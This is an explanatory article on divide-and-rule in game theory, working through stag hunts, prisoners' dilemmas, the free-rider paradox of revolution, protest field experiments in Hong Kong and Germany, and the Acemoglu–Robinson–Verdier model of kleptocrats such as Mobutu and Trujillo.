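# Divide and rule in game theory: how rulers break opposing coalitions

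## What does it mean to divide an opposition, in the terms of game theory?

Divide and rule (from the Latin *divide et impera*), also called "divide and conquer", is the practice of holding power over many people by keeping them from acting together. A ruler can do it by favouring one group over another, by feeding an old quarrel, or by dealing with opponents one at a time. Ancient Rome, for instance, dissolved the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities, after conquering Greece.

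Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. It suits this subject because the ruled usually outnumber the ruler and would often win if they acted together. Whether they act depends on what each of them expects the others to do, and a ruler can influence those expectations. The ruler in a game-theoretic model can be a king, a company, an invader or a defendant in a lawsuit, and the targets are the people the ruler wants to keep from cooperating.

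### Two groups and a tax

Suppose a ruler taxes two groups, farmers and miners. Each group earns 9 a year and owes the ruler 3, so a group that pays keeps 6. If both groups refuse, the ruler's soldiers can't deal with both at once, and each group keeps its 9. If only one refuses, the soldiers seize 8 from it, leaving it with 1, while the group that paid keeps 6.

This is already a game in the technical sense. It has players (the farmers and the miners), choices (pay or refuse) and payoffs (numbers that measure how well each player does under each combination of choices). The ruler isn't a player yet, because the soldiers do the same thing every time.

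A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. The tax game has two, one in which both groups refuse and one in which both pay, leaving aside a third in which the groups choose at random. When both refuse, a group that switches to paying drops from 9 to 6, and when both pay, a group that switches to refusing drops from 6 to 1. So both groups can keep paying year after year without either making a mistake, even though both know they would be better off if both refused.

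Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone. The term covers any game in which everyone does best by acting together, but acting alone is worse than not acting.

Whether the groups reach the good equilibrium or the bad one depends on how confident each is that the other will refuse. Suppose the farmers think the miners will refuse with probability *p*. Refusing then brings the farmers 9*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and paying brings them 6 for sure, so they refuse only if *p* is above 5/8, or 62.5%. Even farmers who hate the tax will pay it if they think the miners are only 60% likely to refuse.

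### From stag hunt to prisoners' dilemma

Now let the ruler announce a standing reward of 5 for any group that pays while the other refuses. The ruler can afford it out of the 8 that the soldiers seize. Only one kind of outcome changes:

| Farmers | Miners | Stag hunt (farmers, miners) | With the reward (farmers, miners) |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | refuse | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |
| refuse | pay | 1, 6 | 1, 11 |
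| pay | refuse | 6, 1 | 11, 1 |
| pay | pay | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

The farmers do better by paying whether the miners refuse (11 against 9) or pay (6 against 1). The miners face the same payoffs, so both groups pay, and that is the only equilibrium. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all are worse off if all defect than if none do. Confidence no longer helps, because even farmers who are certain that the miners will refuse gain by paying.

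The two games are easy to confuse because everyone can end up paying in either one. The legal scholar Richard McAdams, in *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma*, lists the stag hunt among the coordination games that the more famous dilemma obscures. In a stag hunt the groups need assurance that the others will cooperate, while in a prisoners' dilemma they need a way to penalize betrayal.

Repetition can give the groups a reason to refuse together. Suppose they play every year and agree to refuse, on the understanding that if either ever pays, both go back to paying for good. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next year's income counts compared with this year's. If δ is 0.9, an income of 100 next year is worth 90 today. A group that keeps the agreement gets 9 every year, worth 9/(1 − δ) in total. A group that breaks it gets 11 once and 6 a year afterwards,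 worth 11 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when δ is 0.4 or more, so the groups can hold out unless they are very impatient.

Patience isn't enough by itself. Each group also has to find out whether the other paid, and there must be no last year that everyone knows in advance. Nobody would fear punishment in a known last year, so both groups would pay then, and therefore also in the year before, and so on back to the first year. Even for the most patient players, paying every year remains an equilibrium, so repetition makes joint refusal possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) studies a leader who robs some subjects and shares the proceeds with others, and it also shows in theory that repetition can have limited effect.

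### Who moves first, and what never happens

So far the groups have chosen at the same time. Now suppose there is no reward, and the farmers choose first while the miners watch. If the farmers refuse, the miners get 9 by refusing too and 6 otherwise, so they refuse. The farmers can work this out, so they refuse, and the bad equilibrium disappears. Game theorists solve such games by working backwards from the last move.

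Now the ruler can also move, after the farmers and before the miners. If the farmers refuse to pay, the ruler offers the miners 5 to pay. The miners would get 11 by paying and 9 by refusing, so they pay, and the farmers are left with 1. The farmers foresee this and pay in the first place. An observer would record two groups paying their taxes, with no revolt and no bribes. The ruler's offer is an off-path threat, which is a response that the ruler would make if challenged, and which is never seen because it deters the challenge. (The "path" is the course that play actually takes.) A historian who finds no bribes in the accounts therefore can't conclude that bribery played no part. Models of kleptocrats whom every group wants gone rely on this kind of offer.

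A ruler can also divide targets without offering them anything, if they misjudge what the ruler is after. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker who moves against one victim while a bystander looks on. In a scaled version of the paper's illustrations, a victim loses 10 if conquered and 4 by fighting, and the attacker beats a lone victim 80% of the time but two together only 20%. A victim who surrenders therefore loses 10, one who fights alone loses 12 on average (8 + 4), and one who fights alongside the other loses 6 on average (2 + 4). These outcomes are ranked as in a stag hunt, but the three economists deliberately have the bystander choose after seeing whether the victim fights, which removes the ordinary coordination problem, as it did for the miners.

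If the bystander knew she was next, she would join the victim, since losing 6 is better than losing 10, and the victim would fight. But she knows only that the attacker wanted *this* victim. If she puts the chance of being next at *q*, she expects to lose 10*q* by staying out and 6 by joining, so she stays out whenever *q* is 60% or less. The victim expects to fight alone and so surrenders, which leaves the attacker free to turn on the bystander. Che and colleagues see the same logic in the "salami tactics" of Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader who removed his opponents slice by slice while each remaining group could hope to be spared.

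Surprisingly, Che and colleagues find that raising the cost of aggression can help the aggressor. A costly attack suggests to a bystander that the aggressor has a special grievance against that one victim, so the bystander feels less threatened. In their numerical example, once the cost reaches a quarter of the most that any one conquest could be worth, the probability of an attack jumps from zero to about 94%. This jump depends on their assumption that the victims settle into a divided or half-hearted equilibrium, even though at that cost there is still one in which they stand together and deter every attack.

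### Externalities, pivotal targets and promises

When one target makes a deal with the ruler, the others often end up worse off. Economists call this side effect an externality, and a ruler can exploit it. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a claim of 10 against the same company, and a trial costs 12 however many people sue. Together they would net 8, or 4 each. Alone, either would lose 2 by suing. The company offers Ann slightly more than 4, which she accepts whatever Ben does. Ben's claim is then not worth bringing, so he accepts almost nothing. The company has paid a little over 4 to settle claims worth 8 net of the trial cost. Che and Spier (2008) analyse the general case in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* and find that plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and that the problem worsens as the number of plaintiffs grows.

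The company treated Ann and Ben differently even though their claims were identical. *Discriminatory offers*, whose terms differ from one target to another, can be the cheapest solution even when the targets are exactly alike. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), which compares two traditions of research on incentives, the economist Eyal Winter showed this for an employer who wants to be sure that all the workers work, when their efforts reinforce one another. The cheapest scheme pays one worker enough to work even if nobody else does, and pays each further worker only enough to work given that the earlier ones do. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport later showed that the employer can save still more by leaving the workers unsure of their place in the order. But an employer who can observe everyone's actions, and can make each worker's reward depend on what the others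 did, needs no discrimination and only tiny bonuses. This suggests that a ruler can use good information about the targets in place of money.

A target is *pivotal* if changing its choice would change the collective outcome. In a five-member council that votes 3 to 2, each of the three members in the majority is pivotal, because the result flips if any one of them switches. If the vote is 5 to 0, nobody is pivotal. A member who isn't pivotal can sell a vote without changing the result, and so has little reason to ask a high price for it.

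All these offers assume *commitment*, the ability to bind oneself to a promise or threat that one would later prefer to break. Once the miners have paid and the soldiers have taken everything from the farmers, the ruler would rather keep the 5 promised to the miners. If the miners expect this, they refuse alongside the farmers, and the tax collapses. Threats have the same weakness whenever carrying them out would cost the ruler more than it brings in.

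### How a third party breaks cooperation

Journalists and politicians use the maxim "divide and conquer" for almost anything. *Divide and conquer!*, a blog post announcing a paper on the subject, lists examples from a few weeks of news, including car makers dividing and conquering their dealerships and interior designers doing the same to small rooms. In that paper, *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) argue that the maxim stands for several related ideas with different mechanisms and implications. In the 2009 working-paper version, they write that "no single theoretical construct" can capture what people mean by it.

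Posner and colleagues start their taxonomy from the two games above, the stag hunt and the indefinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma. They then add a third party who isn't a player in either game but will be harmed if the players cooperate. The tactics they name for this third party are bribes, penalties and sabotaging communication. The tax example shows how differently each tactic works in the two games.

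In a stag hunt, a ruler can eliminate the equilibrium in which the groups refuse together by offering a bribe above 3, the amount a group gives up by paying when it could have joined a refusal. In the repeated prisoners' dilemma, a bribe only makes betrayal more tempting, and sufficiently patient groups can still keep their agreement. If the ruler increases the reward for betrayal from 5 to 8, the minimum discount factor they need rises from 0.4 to 0.625.

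Penalties can discourage joint refusal without ruling it out. Suppose the soldiers also burn the lone refuser's stores, so that it ends the year with −6 instead of 1. Joint refusal is still an equilibrium of the stag hunt, but each group must now be 80% sure that the other will refuse to risk refusing itself. If nobody refuses, the ruler spends nothing on the harsher penalty. In the repeated game, even a small fine makes joint refusal harder to sustain, provided the ruler can still collect it when both groups refuse. A fine of 1 a year raises the discount factor the groups need from 0.4 to 0.6.

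Cutting communication between the groups does not change their payoffs. In the stag hunt, it keeps two groups that are both ready to refuse from learning this about each other. In the repeated game, it hides betrayal. If each group learns a year late that the other has paid, a traitor collects 11 twice before the punishment starts, and the discount factor needed to sustain joint refusal rises from 0.4 to about 0.63.

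Sowing distrust is a closely related tactic. *A Disruption Mechanism for Bribes* (Cooter and Garoupa, 2014) proposes an anti-corruption scheme with this as its sole aim. The state offers amnesty and a bounty to whichever party to a bribe first secures the punishment of the other. When the bounty exceeds the bribe, the official gains more by confessing than by keeping the money, so the briber has good reason to distrust the official from the start. Here the state is in the ruler's position, and most people would want it to succeed. Posner and colleagues also discuss when dividing people reduces social welfare and when it increases it, with applications from labour law to antitrust.

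Since the mechanisms differ, so do the conditions each one needs:

- Leaving targets to their doubts about one another works when a lone challenger loses badly and nobody can be sure of the rest.
- Bribing one group against another only when a challenge comes requires a ruler who can still act after the challenge has begun, and who has the money to hand.
- Buying a majority for very little requires voters who don't expect to be pivotal.
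- Robbing one's own supporters requires supporters who expect the next ruler to treat them worse.
- Breaking up a coalition requires members who could do better in a different one.
- Picking targets off one at a time requires a first attack that looks like a private quarrel.

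## Why do people who would all gain from revolt fail to revolt?

The tax game treats the farmers and the miners each as a single decision-maker, as do models of kleptocrats who play two groups against each other. But a real group of farmers has thousands of members who each decide separately whether to risk anything, which makes revolt difficult even before a ruler acts.

### The free-rider problem

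The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A public good, such as clean air or the fall of a hated government, benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about. Anyone who will benefit regardless has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

Free riding gets worse as groups grow. Suppose a tariff would bring an industry 1,000 and lobbying for it costs 200. If the industry has four equal firms, each gains 250, so any one of them would pay for the lobbying alone if the others refused. If it has 100 equal firms, each gains 10, and none would. Olson concluded that large groups usually fail to pursue even an interest that all their members share, unless the members face *selective incentives*, meaning rewards only for those who take part or punishments only for those who don't.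 A trade union can't withhold a general wage rise from non-members, but it can offer insurance only to members.

Gordon Tullock, in *The paradox of revolution* (1971), applied this reasoning to revolt by comparing what a citizen can expect from joining and from staying at home. Let *G* be the value of a successful revolution to her and *p* its chance of success without her. Joining raises that chance by a small amount Δ*p*, and exposes her to a risk *r* of losing *L*. Her expected payoffs are then:

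- staying at home: *pG*
- joining: (*p* + Δ*p*)*G* − *rL*

Since *pG* appears in both, it cancels out. She joins only if Δ*p* × *G* is larger than *rL*, so her decision depends on how much she would raise the revolution's chance of success, regardless of how high it already is.

Suppose that freedom is worth 1,000 to each of a million citizens, that each additional participant raises the probability of success by one in a million, and that joining carries a 1% risk of losing 5,000. A citizen who joins gains an expected 0.001 for herself and takes on an expected loss of 50. Across all million citizens, her joining is worth 1,000, which is 20 times her expected loss. Everyone would be better off if everyone joined, but each citizen stays home. As in the prisoners' dilemma, staying home is better for her even if she is confident that the others will join.

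Making the oppression worse barely changes the comparison. If freedom were worth 10,000 to her instead of 1,000, her gain from joining would rise to 0.01, still far below 50. Apolte (2016), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, agrees that on this reasoning there is no consistent link between how deprived a population is and how likely it is to revolt. He also thinks Tullock overlooked unintended revolutions, which grow out of situations where people lose very little by taking part. The paradox is that revolutions happen even though Tullock's figures imply they shouldn't.

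### Selective punishment and selective rewards

A ruler can use the same arithmetic. Doubling the risk of punishment from 1% to 2% doubles the expected cost of joining, from 50 to 100. This works because the punishment falls on participants. Suppose the ruler instead threatens to fine every citizen 5,000 after any failed revolt. If one citizen's joining raises the chance of a failed revolt by one in a million, the fine adds only 0.005 to her expected cost of joining. A collective fine may still work if it leads neighbours to restrain one another, but it gives her almost no reason of her own to stay at home.

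Tullock's comparison also gives the citizen a third option, which is to fight for the ruler for pay. If helping to put down the revolt earns 100 when the government wins, and the government has a 90% chance of winning, the expected reward is 90. A citizen might help the government even though she would prefer the revolution to succeed, because her own effort hardly affects who wins.

Rebel leaders, by contrast, have to offer each participant something worth more than 50 that non-participants don't get. If the revolt has a 10% chance of success and the leaders can deliver rewards only after victory, the land or government post they promise must be worth more than 500. A new government has a limited number of posts, so this works better for a few dozen officers than for a crowd. Tullock's reasoning therefore makes palace coups, whose members expect to hold power afterwards, much easier to explain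 than popular uprisings.

Someone also has to go first, when the danger is greatest. *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion* separates this "first-mover problem" from the general problem of participation and describes how 18th-century merchant sailors dealt with both. Mutineers signed their names in a circle on a document called a round robin, so that a captain couldn't tell who had signed first and single him out as the ringleader.

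### Safety in numbers

Tullock's citizen faces the same 1% risk however many people join her. Suppose instead that the police can arrest 500 people, whatever the size of the crowd. The risk of arrest is then 50% in a crowd of 1,000, 1% in a crowd of 50,000, and 0.1% in a crowd of 500,000. If being arrested means a loss of 5,000, the expected loss from joining falls from 2,500 to 50 and then to 5, so news that others are joining is now a reason to join.

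But even a loss of 5 is far greater than a gain of 0.001. Safety in numbers can't start a revolt unless people also benefit personally from taking part, for example through the relief of expressing anger or a share in the glory. Models of this kind assume such a benefit.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), described each person by a *threshold*, the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does. Radicals have low thresholds and cautious people have high ones. He imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds running from 0 to 99 and one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

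If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop after one broken window. The two crowds differ in only one person's threshold, yet one would look like a mob and the other like law-abiding citizens watching a vandal. Granovetter therefore warns that we cannot infer a crowd's attitudes from its behaviour. In general, the proportion rioting in the next round equals the proportion whose thresholds are at or below the proportion rioting now, and the riot stops growing when the current and next proportions are equal.

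A ruler can therefore protect the regime better by holding back one person, if it is the right one, than by holding back dozens of others, but it is hard to know who that person is. The economist Timur Kuran pointed out in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989) that people under a repressive regime hide their real opinions from one another as well as from the ruler. A regime can look secure until shortly before it falls, so its opponents may be as surprised as its supporters.

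Later economists modeled safety in numbers with *regime-change games*, in which citizens decide at the same time and each knows something the others don't. Mehdi Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles* (2021) uses a standard version as its point of comparison. The regime falls if more than a fraction *q* of the citizens revolt, and everyone who joined a successful revolt receives a benefit *b*. Each citizen knows her own cost of revolting, which is partly common to everyone and partly personal, so it gives her a rough idea of the others' costs.

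In equilibrium, citizens revolt if their cost is below *b*(1 − *q*). This is because a citizen exactly at the cut-off can't tell whether her cost is high or low compared with other people's, so she regards every level of turnout, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. The chance that turnout exceeds *q* is then 1 − *q*. If *b* is 100, citizens will bear a cost of up to 40 when the regime falls at 60% turnout, but only up to 20 when it falls at 80%. The stag hunt had one equilibrium with joint refusal and one without, but here the uncertainty leaves only one equilibrium with a cut-off of this kind. If a ruler makes the regime look harder to overthrow, fewer people will try.

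### What happened when students learned how many others would march

A person who learns that more people will protest than she thought becomes less likely to go if she is a free rider, and more likely to go if she wants safety in numbers. Economists call the protesters' choices *strategic substitutes* in the first case and *strategic complements* in the second. Most recent models of protest assume complements. Laboratory games involve only a handful of people, so testing this assumption on a crowd requires a real protest.

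In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied who joined the march that Hong Kong's democrats held every 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and what percentage of the other participants in the study planned to go. Students earned a bonus for guessing within two percentage points. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17%, and asked everyone again how many they thought would actually turn up. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. The final sample was 1,234 students who were born in Hong Kong or had moved there before high school.

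The same news raised some students' expectations and lowered others', so the researchers analysed the two groups separately. Students who had guessed below 17% raised their estimate of actual turnout by about 4.5 percentage points because of the information, and those who had guessed above it lowered theirs by about 9.5. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of marchers:

| Guess before the march | Marched, not told the figure | Marched, told the figure |
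|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of their peers planned to than they had expected, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of expected turnout reduced a student's own chance of marching by a little over half a point.

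Only 37 students in the sample marched, so the result rests on few people. The drop among students who had guessed too low is significant only at the 10% level, while the evidence for the rise among those who had guessed too high is much stronger. Turnout was also self-reported. But the most obvious sources of error would have pushed the result the other way. A student who wanted to please the researchers, or who took a high figure as a sign that the cause was good, would have been more likely to march after hearing that more people planned to.

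The experiment doesn't fully support Tullock either. A student who believed that her presence made no difference to the march's success would have stayed home however many others she expected to join. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that some students thought the march needed a certain number of people to count as a success, and felt free to skip it if they expected enough others to go. They also found that students thought a violent crackdown was more likely at a larger protest, contrary to the idea of safety in numbers. A small protest may also be a better place to show friends one's commitment. The evidence for each of these explanations is only suggestive.

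March organizers and the police seem to expect the opposite. Organizers' crowd estimates are consistently higher than independent ones, and police estimates consistently lower. Both may care more about how strong the movement looks to the government than about how their figures affect the next march. But if Hong Kong's other potential marchers resemble these students, a ruler might keep more of them at home by exaggerating the opposition's size than by hiding it.

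### When free riding wins out over safety in numbers

Later experiments have found both patterns. For *Free-Riding for Future*, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) recruited 1,510 potential climate protesters in Germany's four largest cities and told a random selection of them how many others were expected to go. When expected participation rose by one percentage point, a person's own chance of taking part fell by 0.67 points. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) worked with a European party during a national election and found that canvassers did less when they learned that more of their peers would be canvassing. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, the same team studied far-right protests in Berlin and Erfurt and the counter-protests against them. High forecasts of turnout for their own side made right-wing supporters less willing to protest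 but left-wing supporters more willing. The team's explanation is that the left-wing protests were more fun, that their supporters had closer ties to the movement, and that most of society approved of them.

Shadmehr offers a more general reason why the pattern varies. Suppose a citizen cares whether her own participation will be decisive, and the protest needs 30% of the population. If she expects 10% to join, news that 20% will join makes her more likely to be decisive. If she expects 50%, news that 60% will join makes her less likely to be. Her reason to join is strongest when expected turnout is close to the number required. So in his model, citizens' choices are substitutes when the required fraction is below a certain level, as with a march that aims to voice discontent, and complements when it is above that level, as in an attempt to topple a strong regime.

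For some values in Shadmehr's model, a regime is more likely to fall when it takes more people to overthrow it, because citizens are less able to leave the job to others. A weak regime can survive because everyone expects someone else to overthrow it.

The field evidence comes from legal, fairly safe protests, where free riding should be strongest. Cantoni and colleagues expect safety in numbers to matter more where any protest is illegal and a crackdown is practically certain, or where a single uprising will either remove the dictator or be crushed. The Hong Kong and German experiments did not test those conditions, under which a ruler would also gain the most from keeping people apart.

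### Duty, anger and the pleasure of taking part

Many protesters would reject Tullock's calculation. They protest because they are angry, because they think it is their duty, or because they enjoy standing up to a government that has humiliated them, which the political scientist Elisabeth Wood called the "pleasure in agency". When Cantoni and colleagues surveyed 59 people who had joined the 2017 march, 28 said they believed it would produce political change, and 27 said being politically active was an important part of their identity.

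Motives like these explain why some people march, but Shadmehr objects that they don't resolve the paradox. They imply there never was one, because taking part brings a private reward or leaves people no worse off on balance. The ruler can also still deter such people by raising the punishment. A citizen whose sense of duty is worth 60 to her will join when the expected punishment is 50 but stay at home if the ruler doubles it to 100.

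Shadmehr's own solution keeps Tullock's assumptions and adds that people care about their fellow citizens. As a country grows, the chance that one person is decisive shrinks in proportion to its population, but the number of people who would benefit grows at the same rate, so the effects cancel. In the example above, a citizen's joining is worth 1,000 to the country as a whole, and she loses 50 by joining. She will join if she values each other person's freedom at a little over 5% of her own.

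That gives a ruler another reason to set groups against each other. Suppose half of the million citizens are farmers and half are miners, and the farmers stop caring about the miners' freedom. A farmer who joins the revolt now produces only 500 in benefits that she cares about, so she must value each fellow farmer's freedom at 10% of her own before she will join. This doubles the concern for others that a revolt requires, and the ruler doesn't have to punish or pay anyone.

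## How can a ruler whom every group wants gone stay in power?

Suppose the farmers and the miners have each solved their free-rider problem, so each group acts as one. Both want the ruler gone and together they can remove him, yet he may stay in power for decades. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled the Congo for 32 years, Rafael Trujillo ruled the Dominican Republic for 31, and the Somoza family ruled Nicaragua for 42, all with little support outside a narrow clique. Economists call such rulers kleptocrats, because they run the state to enrich themselves. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) explain their survival by an off-path threat, meaning one the ruler never has to carry out. If either group challenged him, he would buy off the other, so neither group challenges him.

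### Propose, counter-offer, reply

The model has two groups of producers of equal size. In every period the ruler sets a separate tax rate for each group and can pay either of them a lump sum. He also collects *Z*, the income from natural resources such as copper or oil, and *F*, the foreign aid that donors would stop paying if he fell. If the groups remove him, they set up a permanent democracy, abolish taxes and split *Z* equally.

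Each period runs as follows:

1. The ruler announces taxes and payments for each group.
2. Either group can propose to the other that they remove him. If neither does, the announced policy takes effect.
3. If one group makes the proposal, the ruler answers with a counter-offer, meaning new taxes and payments for both groups. He has to fund it from that period's income.
4. The group that received the proposal (the invited group) accepts or declines. If it accepts, the ruler falls. If it declines, he stays and the counter-offer takes effect.
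5. People decide how much to work, knowing the tax they face.

The ruler's most generous counter-offer exempts the invited group from tax that period and gives it *Z*, *F* and everything he can take from the challenger. But once the challenge is over, he has no reason to keep paying, so he returns to his usual taxes, and the invited group knows that he will.

The invited group therefore compares a bribe now and exploitation later with democracy for ever. Let *B* be what it gets in the period of the bribe, *E* what it gets in each later period of exploitation, and *D* what it gets in each period of democracy. With a discount factor of δ, it declines the proposal if

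*B* + δ*E*/(1 − δ) ≥ *D*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives a simpler form:

(1 − δ)*B* + δ*E* ≥ *D*

The left side is a weighted average of the bribe and the exploitation, and a more patient group puts more weight on the exploitation.

### A worked example

In the model, people work less when they keep less of what they earn. Let the elasticity of labour supply be 1, so a 1% fall in take-home pay cuts work by about 1%. Let each unit of work produce 2, and let *Z* and *F* be zero.

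In a democracy, each group then produces 4 a period with effort worth 2, so it gains 2. Under a tax of 50%, it works half as much, produces 2, pays 1 in tax and puts in effort worth 0.5, which leaves it with 0.5. The ruler collects 1 from each group, the most he can, since a higher rate would discourage so much work that revenue would fall.

If one group proposes removing the ruler, he can exempt the other from tax, which leaves it with 2, and give it the 1 he collects from the proposer. The second group would get this 3 once and 0.5 in every later period, whereas removing the ruler would give it 2 in every period. It declines the proposal if 3(1 − δ) + 0.5δ is at least 2, which is true when the discount factor δ is 0.4 or less. The first group foresees this and never makes the proposal, so the ruler taxes both at 50% and pays no bribes.

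The challenger already pays 50% here, so a failed challenge would cost it nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the ruler could still deter challenges by paying each group a vanishingly small sum, which it would lose by challenging him.

If δ is 0.6, the ruler can't keep the tax at 50%. The bribe is still worth 3, but the groups now care more about what follows it, so each must get at least 1.33 a period. The ruler has to cut the tax to about 18%, and his income falls from 2 a period to 1.2. A challenge now also costs the challenger money, because the ruler would raise its tax from 18% to 50%.

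The ruler in this model always survives, however patient the groups are, because he can cut taxes far enough. But he can steal less when they are more patient. If δ is 0.9, the figure used earlier for a year's delay, he can tax at only about 3%. The model therefore explains severe kleptocracy only if a period is much longer than a year. At 0.9 a year, δ falls to 0.4 over a period of nearly nine years, and the ruler would have to keep paying the bribe for that long. Acemoglu and colleagues say in a footnote that their period is not a year.

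The article's condition for an unconstrained kleptocracy gives a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the 2003 working paper has the same formula. The formula appears to contain an error, because it follows from the constraint above only if an exploited group gets 1 a period, and the article's own payoff formula gives the group 0.5. The article's later condition for unequal groups gives a threshold of 0.4 when the inequality is zero.

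### What makes the ruler's position easier

The table shows the highest discount factor at which the ruler can still tax both groups at 50%. A higher number means he can exploit more patient groups.

| Case | Highest δ |
|---|---|
| Productivity 2 in both groups, no rents or aid | 0.40 |
| Aid of 1 a period | 0.57 |
| Resource rents of 1 a period | 0.43 |
| Aid of 1, productivity 1 in both groups | 0.77 |
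| Aid of 1, productivity 4 in both groups | 0.45 |
| Productivity 3 in one group and 1 in the other, no rents or aid | 0.07 |

Foreign aid helps the ruler because he can add it to the bribe, while the groups would lose it by removing him. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Cold War aid may have propped up African kleptocrats in this way. The result depends on donors cutting off the money when the ruler falls. Aid that would continue under democracy counts as part of *Z* and lowers the threshold from 0.57 to 0.43. If donors would give a democracy more than they give the ruler, he might not survive at all.

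The ruler can offer all of the resource rents, *Z*, to the invited group for one period, while democracy would give that group half of *Z* in every period. An extra unit of rents therefore adds 1 − δ to the left side of the constraint and 1/2 to the right side, so it helps the ruler only if δ is below 1/2. The threshold in the example never rises above 0.5, however large the rents are.

When groups are more patient, rents make the ruler tax less. At a discount factor of 0.6, rents of 1 a period lower the tax from 18% to about 13%, and with rents above 4 he has to abolish taxes and share some of the rents. He still ends up richer, because he keeps most of them. Acemoglu and colleagues think impatient groups are the more realistic case, since kleptocracies seem common in resource-rich countries such as Nigeria and Liberia, but they call this "casual empiricism".

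Poverty helps a ruler who has outside money. With aid of 1 a period, halving the groups' productivity from 2 to 1 raises the threshold from 0.57 to 0.77, because each group would then get only 0.5 a period under democracy, which the ruler can easily outbid. Without rents or aid, productivity doesn't affect the threshold, because doubling it multiplies the bribe, the exploited group's income and the gains from democracy all by four.

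### Does inequality help or hurt the ruler?

Acemoglu and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect of inequality between the groups. In the abstract, they list greater inequality among the conditions that make kleptocracy more likely. In the introduction they list *less* inequality, and in the conclusion they write that greater inequality may constrain the ruler. The algebra supports the introduction and conclusion, as does the reason given in the abstract, that more productive groups are harder to buy off.

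Suppose one group has a productivity of 3 and the other 1. Democracy would pay the richer group 4.5 a period. If the poorer group proposes a revolt, the ruler can waive the richer group's tax but add only 0.25 taken from the poorer one. The bribe comes to 4.75, barely more than democracy pays every period, so the threshold discount factor drops to 0.07. With a discount factor of 0.4, the ruler would have to cut the richer group's tax to about 4%, while still taxing the poorer group at 50%.

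Acemoglu and colleagues use this result to explain why kleptocracies are rare in African countries with a strong producer group, such as the cattle owners of Botswana or the sugar planters of Mauritius. But the result depends on the order of moves. They note that if the ruler could wait until both groups had agreed to remove him before choosing which to bribe, he would pick the poorer. Inequality would then help him, because he could use the richer group's taxes to pay the bribe. In the example, he could tax the poorer group at 50% and still buy it off at any discount factor up to about 0.86. They consider their own order more plausible, but a ruler might learn of a plot only after both groups have joined.

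### Mobutu and Trujillo

Mobutu's Congo fits the model's conditions well. It was poor, it held about 15% of the world's copper deposits, and Western donors and lenders kept sending money. It had some 200 ethnic groups and no large class able to stand up to him. By the early 1980s, estimates put his fortune at $5 billion. In 1992, income per head was less than half its level at independence in 1960.

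Mobutu kept other politicians dependent on him by moving them in and out of office. Of the 212 people who held leading posts in his first decade in power, 29 went straight from office to prison, and he removed another 26 for disloyalty or dishonesty. Nguza Karl-i-Bond opposed him in the 1960s and became his foreign minister in the 1970s. The regime sentenced him to death for treason in 1977, and Mobutu made him prime minister two years later. By 1981 he was in exile, where he became known for a book attacking the regime. By 1985 he was Mobutu's ambassador in Washington.

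Trujillo used similar methods in the Dominican Republic. Members of Congress had to sign their own resignations when they took office, and some reportedly learned in the middle of a speech that they had resigned. Between 1942 and 1947, the 19-member Senate had 32 resignations. In the countryside, peasants who wanted land from the state needed a certificate of good conduct from the local authority.

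But the Dominican Republic had no great mineral wealth, and Trujillo got little foreign aid. Acemoglu and colleagues point to the country's poverty in 1930, which made support cheap to buy, and to the lack of an old landowning elite, which had fled the Haitian occupation of the 19th century. The second explanation fits the model better, because in the model poverty matters only if the ruler has outside money. Trujillo also had more support than the model allows for. The historian Richard Turits found that giving peasants land won the regime a good deal of loyalty.

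Mobutu and Trujillo openly rewarded and punished people year after year, but in the model nobody ever challenges the ruler, so nobody sees a bribe. Acemoglu and colleagues conjecture that some challenges and punishments would occur if the players were uncertain about one another. Mobutu and Trujillo also mostly targeted individual politicians and officers, while the ruler in the model deals with whole groups of producers. Both rulers kept everyone replaceable, which is close to the model's idea but does not test it.

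### Three assumptions behind the result

The ruler's survival depends on whether he can make a counter-offer after one group has committed itself and before the other has replied. If he had to stand by the taxes he announced, the invited group would compare exploitation for ever with democracy for ever, and would accept any proposal unless it was already doing as well as it would in a democracy. In the example without rents or aid, he could then collect nothing, however impatient the groups were. So groups that can agree in secret, or act on the same day, take away most of his advantage. The counter-offer also has to be believable, as his promise to the miners had to be in the tax game.

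The ruler must also be able to treat the groups differently. If the law forced him to give both groups the same taxes and payments, the best he could offer the invited group in the example would be a period without tax. That is worth 2, the same as one period of democracy, but exploitation would follow, so any group that cared at all about the future would refuse. With aid of 1 to share equally between the groups, his threshold would be 0.25 instead of 0.57.

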